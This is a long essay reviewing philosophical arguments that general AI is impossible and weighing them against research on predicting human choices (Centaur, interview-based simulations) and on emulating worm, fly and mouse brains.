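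Machine learning also relies on averages. Developers adjust a program until its average error on past examples is small, but this predicts how well the program will do in future only if future cases resemble the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never stay the same for long enough to meet this condition. The computer scientist Walid Saba (2022), reviewing their book, gives driverless cars as an example. Once many are on the road, they change how traffic behaves, so records of earlier traffic become a poor guide.

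Peters's gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because it is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it perfectly. They reply, correctly, that real complex systems are not so simple, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why nobody can model a brain. Their point about machine learning shows only that success on past data does not guarantee future success, and people have no such guarantee either. They think people differ because the brain can respond well to new situations "without any preparation". But hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and then a childhood, have prepared every human brain. That preparation is useful, and animals can cope, only if the past is some guide to the future, in which case a machine can learn from it too.

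Critics who argue that the human mind cannot be modelled are right to reject one common reply. Supporters of neural networks sometimes cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like. The theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. It also assumes a fixed function, whereas people and their circumstances change.

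They are less convincing on Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They call the principle a conjecture and note that simulating a brain in full would require the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy. But they also argue that even an exact simulation would not help, because it would follow only one of the many courses an unpredictable system might take. A person also follows only one course, and an exact simulation of someone's brain would respond to events as sensibly as that person does, even though it could not predict the future.

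### What they say about language models

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that how people behave in dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it, and that general intelligence requires this ability. ChatGPT was released three years later, in the same week as the first edition of their book.

In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to language models, which they regard as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will anything. They also add a discussion of practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. In the 2026 paper, they say practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and claim that nobody could ever obtain the data to train a machine in it.

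The prediction about dialogue has fared badly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a language model, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the person 73% of the time. A longer test would be harder to pass. But the 2019 argument was that a model of dialogue is impossible, with no exception for one that works for five minutes on almost any subject.

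Landgrebe and Smith now concentrate on the quality of the evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose problems people had checked. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test that included unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the old one, though the new problems were also longer and harder. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but many of the faults made models look worse, because the tests rejected correct answers.

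Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't prove machines incapable, but they predict that machines will fail on well-designed ones. They argue that a model cannot handle sequences of text missing from its training data. Six weeks after the date of their paper, Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and no training data contained it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows fixed rules and is therefore not a complex system. That distinction is reasonable, but they would have to give up the general form of their prediction to make it.

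### Impossible, or only beyond present methods?

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that no *known* mathematics can model a complex system like the brain with the claim that no *possible* mathematics could. The first claim may be true, but to establish the second they would need a proof like Turing's, and they offer none. Instead they argue that each existing method is inadequate and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who saw no prospect of anything better. Rapaport replies that people who lived before the invention of calculus could not have imagined it either.

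Landgrebe and Smith largely concede the point in their 2026 paper. They write that they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once we know its equations and starting state. They claim only that nobody can obtain these, and they refer to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. That claim is about what people can find out, and it is much harder to defend as permanent than a theorem would be.

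Rapaport also asks why a model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith demand that driverless cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it, and driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for years without it. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport thinks a complete model might even be a handicap. Animals filter out most of what happens around them, because a creature that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

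Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a perfect model. They say that mathematics can describe only regular behaviour, so we have no adequate model of a brain at any level of accuracy. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they similarly hold that most systems do not behave regularly enough to predict. But irregular systems usually have some regularities. The atmosphere is one of their examples, yet forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before.

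Simon also asks what it means to cope with a complex world. People cope with a hurricane by using rough predictions, because nobody knows exactly what it will do, and the best of these predictions come from computers. If rough predictions are enough for coping, machines can have them too. If they are not enough, people do not cope either, and a machine would not need to cope in order to match them.

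### Predicting a storm and producing one

The weather also illustrates two meanings of "emulate". Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, write that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. A forecaster wants to know where a particular hurricane will reach land. Chaos makes this impossible to predict more than a couple of weeks ahead, because nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

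But a weather program can also produce hurricanes that never happened. If we run it twice from slightly different starting conditions, the two runs will soon predict rain in Paris on different days, but both will still contain realistic fronts, seasons and storms. As Simon points out, someone who wants to upload their own mind to a computer may need something like the perfect forecast, but general intelligence requires only another system of the same kind. Similarly, identical twins can't predict what each other will say, yet both are intelligent.

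Intelligence produces answers, plans and decisions, and a simulated calculation gives a real answer, so it is no objection that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. A better objection is that meteorologists know the equations for moving air, while nobody knows the equations for thought, but recent weather programs weaken this one too. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network that learned from 39 years of weather records without being programmed with the equations of motion. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Physics helped indirectly, because the records came partly from conventional models. Even so, the network learned to predict a chaotic, driven system from its past, an approach that Landgrebe and Smith say cannot work for minds.

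Even if anything intelligent must be complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, Simon sees no reason why a digital system could not be. A neural network in training changes constantly, can get stuck in one region of its possible states, and can react strongly to tiny differences. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a program only imitates some of the output of a complex system. But a good enough imitation of the output is enough for anyone who judges intelligence by what a system does.

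### Dreyfus and the sense of what matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a different criticism of AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers at the time practised symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons from them. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that skilled people do not reason from explicit facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of learning to drive. A beginner follows a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine and could not state a rule that covers every case.

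He also thought that rules could not supply a sense of relevance. Suppose a program is planning a dinner and one guest breaks an arm. This affects what to serve, since steak is hard to cut with one hand, but not what time to start. A programmer can add a rule about broken arms, but the rule will have exceptions, so the program needs another rule to decide when the first applies, and so on. A person with a body, needs and a social upbringing usually sees what matters. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. It is the problem of how a program can determine what an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact it has.

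The history of symbolic AI largely supports Dreyfus. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. After decades of work it contained tens of millions of statements, but it never came close to general intelligence. Dreyfus was less successful when he treated the way people do something as evidence that machines could not do it. He had scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one. Programs that search through millions of positions now beat every human player without the intuition he thought strong play required.

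Dreyfus's objection to rules doesn't apply to neural networks, because nobody writes rules for them about their subject. They adjust their responses to examples, somewhat as people do when they practise. Dreyfus recognised this but thought the problem of relevance would return, because any set of examples has many features in common and a network may pick the wrong one. In 1992 he and his brother told a story, which may be a legend, about a network trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to do well, but its makers discovered that it had learned to recognise the lighting on the day the tanks were photographed. Dreyfus concluded that a network would have to share people's needs, desires and kind of body to generalise as they do.

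Language models have weakened that conclusion. People write about what they notice and care about, so a model trained on their writing can acquire much of their sense of relevance second-hand. Today's models can identify steak as a bad choice for someone with a broken arm, who would struggle to cut it, even though the models have no bodies.

Writing is less help with bodily skills, which people can rarely put into words. Dreyfus is closest here to what Landgrebe and Smith say about practical intelligence. But a machine can generate its own training data by trying things out, so Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no such data could exist is too strong. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues described a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by trial and error in a simulation. It then completed an hour-long mountain hike in about the time recommended for people. Walking uphill is far simpler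 than the manual work of a nurse or a plumber, so Dreyfus may have been right that bodily skill would be among the last things machines acquire.

### New uses for old things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can achieve general intelligence, because intelligence depends on an organism's situation. Their argument starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature, for good or ill. Stairs afford climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. General intelligence, they say, includes the ability to find new affordances, as when someone plugs a leaking roof with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and tapes it in place.

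They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty from a window. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell us that its corners can crack coconuts. But they describe an algorithm as working by deduction from a fixed set of categories. They compare its world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by their shape. A person can ignore that system and use scissors and sticky tape.

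They also argue that an algorithm cannot want anything. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and will die if it stops, so things can be good or bad for it. They think a program has no reason to prefer one use of an object to another, because it has no needs. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger develops this contrast and predicts that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He therefore doubts that computers can be generally intelligent, but leaves open the possibility that people could make something else that is.

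Evolution poses a problem for the argument about lists. Every possible genome is a combination of the same four letters, which were fixed long ago, like the LEGO bricks. Yet feathers, which probably first served for warmth or display, became useful for flight. A fixed alphabet does not determine what its combinations can do, because that also depends on the world they operate in. A language model likewise works with a fixed set of word fragments, but no programmer has to list the uses of a screwdriver for it.

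There is also a direct counterexample. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm to configure a set of transistors as an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio receiver, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up a nearby computer's signal instead of producing its own. The program's categories included switches and transistors but no aerials or radio waves. The algorithm found this new use for the tracks because the researchers tested its designs in the physical world.

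Psychologists measure this ability by asking for unusual uses of ordinary objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for new uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. The chatbots had learned from human writing, and nobody checked whether the suggestions worked. The study is therefore better evidence that algorithms can propose new uses than that they can improvise in a real emergency.

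Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input, whereas an organism also acts from its own internal history. A commenter in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that language models have plenty of internal history, in their trained parameters and in the text of the current conversation. This answers the point about history but not the one about needs, since language models do not have to keep themselves alive. But people can give a machine goals, and a machine that mends a leaking roof is useful whether or not it wanted to mend it.

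The argument also holds only if brains do something that no computer can simulate. If a computer could simulate a crow's brain, body and surroundings, the simulated crow would be an algorithm that finds new uses for twigs. Roli and colleagues cite Penrose approvingly on mathematical insight, but they do not identify any process in a crow that a simulation would have to leave out.

### Must one model a mind in order to build one?

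Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the assumption that engineers can build only what they can model. Saba challenges this with programs in the language LISP that can rewrite themselves as they run. By Turing's theorem, there is no general method for predicting what such programs will do, yet programmers write and run them anyway. The example shows that people can build things whose behaviour they cannot predict, but it does not show that a computer can do what a brain does, because every LISP program is something a computer can run.

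Flight is a more instructive case. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The Wright brothers had no model of a bird and no general theory of turbulent air. Ludwig Prandtl did not publish a workable theory of lift for real wings until 1918, fifteen years after their first powered flight. But in 1901 the brothers tested about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel and used the measurements to calculate how much lift a full-sized wing would give, so they had a rough model of the machine they were building. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that AI engineers have no model as good, because no one can yet calculate from a network's design whether it will be generally intelligent.

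Evolution produced crows and people without a model of a brain, a wing or anything else. Landgrebe and Smith reply that engineers cannot repeat this on a computer, because nobody can model how evolution works. But this reply repeats the disputed assumption that engineers must model something to reproduce it, and applies it to evolution instead of the mind. Farmers bred sheepdogs long before anyone knew about genes. They had no model of a dog's brain or of heredity, only the ability to recognise a good sheepdog and the patience to breed from it. They did start with wolves, and engineers have no comparable starting point. That makes the engineers' task harder, but it is not a mathematical obstacle.

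These cases suggest that a builder can do without a model of the product if they have a test for improvement and a way of producing variations that are sometimes better. Gradient descent provides both when engineers can measure error, which is why they can train networks that they do not understand. Landgrebe and Smith accept something similar outside AI. In the introduction to their essay on reality and mathematics, they write that progress depends on "flexible heuristics" that let people intervene without an exhaustive description. Whether such methods can reach general intelligence depends on how good the tests are and how far small improvements lead, and the theory of complex systems does not settle either question.

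Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thinks Landgrebe and Smith's case is better evidence that nobody can guarantee an intelligent machine's safety than that nobody can build one. Engineers may be able to build a system without a model that predicts what it will do, but without one they cannot prove in advance that it will behave well.

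## How well has human thought been modelled so far?

Researchers can now predict many simple human choices better than psychology's specialised theories can, which counts against the claim that human behaviour is too irregular to model at all. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm, but this matters mainly to people who hope to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain.

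### Predicting choices in experiments

Most psychological theories cover one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles or remembering a list. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model meant to cover as many kinds as possible. The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. A typical text describes two slot machines and lists what one participant chose and won on each turn. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Training took five days on one chip.

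Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice a person makes, its error for that choice is −ln *p*. Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised theories, so Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the person's choice, and the theories about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

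Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another had three slot machines, while the training data had only games with two or with more than three. A third used logic questions, a subject they had deliberately left out of training.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised theory |
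|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The errors can be compared only within a row, because the experiments offered different numbers of options. The theory for three slot machines was also a weak baseline. Its settings came from a game with two machines, and it did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

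### Does Centaur explain anything?

The main complaint about Centaur is in the title of one critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Psychologists want to know why people choose as they do, and no one can read the answer from a network's 70 billion parameters. Critics generally value the data more than the model. Even *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which questions whether prediction amounts to explanation, praises the work of putting so many experiments into a common form.

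Centaur may also predict well for uninteresting reasons. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same key five times will often press it again, and a model can learn this without using any information about the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly suggests that hidden regularities in the data may contribute to Centaur's success.

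The original paper contains some support for this criticism. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice in two experiments without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised theories. But habits and repetition are part of human behaviour too, and a complete theory would have to include them. The comparison also favoured Centaur because each theory used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to a person from their earlier choices.

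A more damaging objection is that Centaur doesn't behave like a person when it simulates one. Tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, mentions that it recalls more digits than people do and gives superhuman reaction times. Its training data included an experiment on remembering digits, so the task was not new to it. Musslick (2025) points out how useful a reliable simulated participant would be, but it would have to behave like a person across tasks, which is harder than predicting a real person's next choice.

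Binz and colleagues had tried this in three experiments by letting Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. In one game with two slot machines, it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. So Centaur can imitate people in some tasks but not in others, and users cannot safely assume that it will imitate them in a new task.

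Binz and colleagues' best answer to the complaint about explanation is a case study they wrote before these critiques appeared. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. As a formal rule, this scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that blended the two strategies was easy to understand and scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

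This shows that a model nobody understands can help people find an explanation by identifying which choices are predictable and therefore worth explaining. It is one small example, and the researchers appear to have improved the rule and scored it on the same participants, so its fit may be slightly overstated.

### Telling noise from failure

No model could predict every choice, because people do not always make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose someone picks option A 80% of the time and option B otherwise, with no pattern. The best possible prediction is always A, which is right 80% of the time. A perfect model would give A a probability of 80%, and its average error would be

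−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50

A worse model that gave A a probability of 60% would have an average error of 0.59. A better model could remove only 0.09 of that, because the other 0.50 is noise. We can therefore conclude little from Centaur's average error of 0.44 until we know how much of it is noise.

Researchers estimate the noise by asking the same people the same question twice. Some of the model's errors are unavoidable if people contradict themselves, but when they give the same answer both times and the model still gets it wrong, it has missed a real pattern in their answers.

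A model can predict people's answers better than their own previous answers do, so people's agreement with themselves is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit. The person in the example gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while the perfect model is right 80% of the time.

What counts as noise also depends on the information the model is given. In the two experiments where Binz and colleagues could estimate a ceiling, Centaur exceeded it by using each person's earlier choices, which the estimate did not take into account. Without those choices, Centaur reached only about half of the ceiling. Some behaviour that looks random when each choice is considered alone can therefore be predicted from earlier choices, so we can't be sure that the remaining variation is random.

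### Simulating particular people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this benchmark to test simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played games for real money, and repeated these measures two weeks later. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a person has said and answers on their behalf, without seeing their own answers to the questions being tested.

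The last column in the table shows what fraction of the way each method gets from always giving the most common answer to matching people's own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
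| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of people's own consistency, not of their answers. Reporting the result this way makes any method look good, since always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. The ceiling on a model's accuracy could also be higher than 79.5%. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, a perfect model could match about 88% of the answers.

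Even so, the simulations clearly captured something about individuals beyond their age, gender and politics. Some of this was simple retrieval. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions. For about four in ten, the interviews contain evidence the model can reason from. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss at work.

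The simulations failed at the games, in which people decided how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or contribute to a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 on average and were strongly correlated, at 0.90, so inconsistency in people's choices does not explain the failure. The simulations chose too much like someone trying to earn as much as possible, and the long interviews did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

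### Forty years of the worm

Centaur and these simulated people copy behaviour without copying what goes on in the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

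The roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, is the obvious place to start. In 1986 biologists published a map of the worm's wiring, pieced together from five worms over 15 years. There are now about ten maps of individual worms, yet the best simulations reproduce only a small part of what a worm does. OpenWorm, begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but its simulated neurons get no information back from the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback. Its worm uses 136 detailed model neurons to sense its surroundings and zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It has no other behaviours, while a real worm also learns, sleeps, and changes how it searches when food runs out.

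When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the wiring map does not predict. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't wired to. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. The wiring also varies between worms, and up to half of the connections in one may be absent or different in another of the same age and sex.

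Biologists also lack enough recordings to check their models against. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the best recordings of the worm cover about half. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. By the report's calculation, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, if more data keeps helping at the same rate. Recording that many worms would be a large experiment, but the difficulty is practical rather than mathematical.

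### Simulated flies

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but simulations of it have recently done better. In 2024 a consortium published the complete wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used that wiring to build a simple working model. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses, whether they excite or inhibit, and one constant for the whole brain. The model still predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions.

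In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The resulting virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that much of this behaviour does not come from the wiring. The team chose by hand how a few neurons steer the body, and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual system is active but has little effect on what the fly does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

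Popular demonstrations claimed much more. After researchers released the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find, and most did not show a brain turning sensations into actions. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* admitted that it had been overtrained on one song and hardly used its vision.

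A more careful experiment came in October. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of a female fly. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and trained nothing. Two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs, linked the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies then searched for 32 sources of odour behind walls.

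| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Neurons rewired to different partners | 18% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

Each neuron in the rewired network kept the same number of connections and the same balance of excitation and inhibition, so the difference between 95% and 18% comes from which neurons connect to which. This is strong evidence that a wiring map contains much of the information needed for at least one behaviour, although the researchers' rule for steering the legs also helped.

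Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven passed, four failed, and the other four gave partial results or worked only with something added. One of these needed an electrical connection that the map omits, and two needed background activity. In the model, an odour activated 68% of the cells in a region where real odours activate 5 to 10%. The researchers could correct this by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its strength, but they knew to do so only because others had measured living flies. In one test, the model turned away from the side that a real fly would turn towards.

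Training can fill some of these gaps. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a model that connects the fly's wiring to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. Researchers presented it at a neuroscience conference in November. When they prompted it to walk left or right, the model's neurons that carry commands from the brain became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. These patterns matter as evidence because a flexible enough model can learn the right behaviour without working the way a fly does.

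### Mouse and human brains

In 2025 researchers published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors. It has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain, but only 0.2% of the mouse's. Many of its connections lead outside it, so it can't produce behaviour as a complete fly brain can. But the researchers had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, which lets others study how wiring relates to activity. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a similar combination of wiring and activity for the whole brain of a young zebrafish.

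The largest comparable sample from a human is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The map would also have the same gaps as the worm and fly maps, and nobody expects to be able to fill them by recording every neuron in a human brain.

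### Whether thought resists modelling

Centaur is a counterexample to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no model of a brain is adequate at any level of accuracy, at least if an adequate model only has to predict what people choose in experiments. They could answer that experiments are unusually orderly, with fixed instructions and a few options. This is a reasonable reply, because nobody has predicted a person's decisions over a year of ordinary life with similar success. But they would then have to give up the claim that accuracy is impossible at every level, and the question would be how far the regularities in people's choices extend.

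In the AI-by-Learning theorem, the engineer's program has to match human behaviour only slightly more often than chance. Centaur does far better than that on its experiments, which supports Guerzhoy's criticism that human data are easier to learn from than the worst cases in the proof. But this doesn't refute the theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues could say that 160 experiments are a tiny sample of human situations.

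The fly gives some support to people who stress the importance of the body, because it found almost nothing when its leg commands no longer depended on its senses. But its body and surroundings were simulated too, so a computer can reproduce an animal's dependence on its body, at least for finding an odour.

None of this research tests Deutsch's claim about creativity. Predicting which slot machine someone will choose is very different from predicting a new scientific theory. Popper argued that predicting a new theory is impossible, because anyone who could predict it in detail would already have it. If he was right, failing to predict an idea is no evidence that a machine could not come up with it.

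The worm still has not been emulated 40 years after its wiring was mapped. This is evidence that emulation may not follow soon after a wiring map, but much weaker evidence that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains, and most of the measurements they need do not exist yet.
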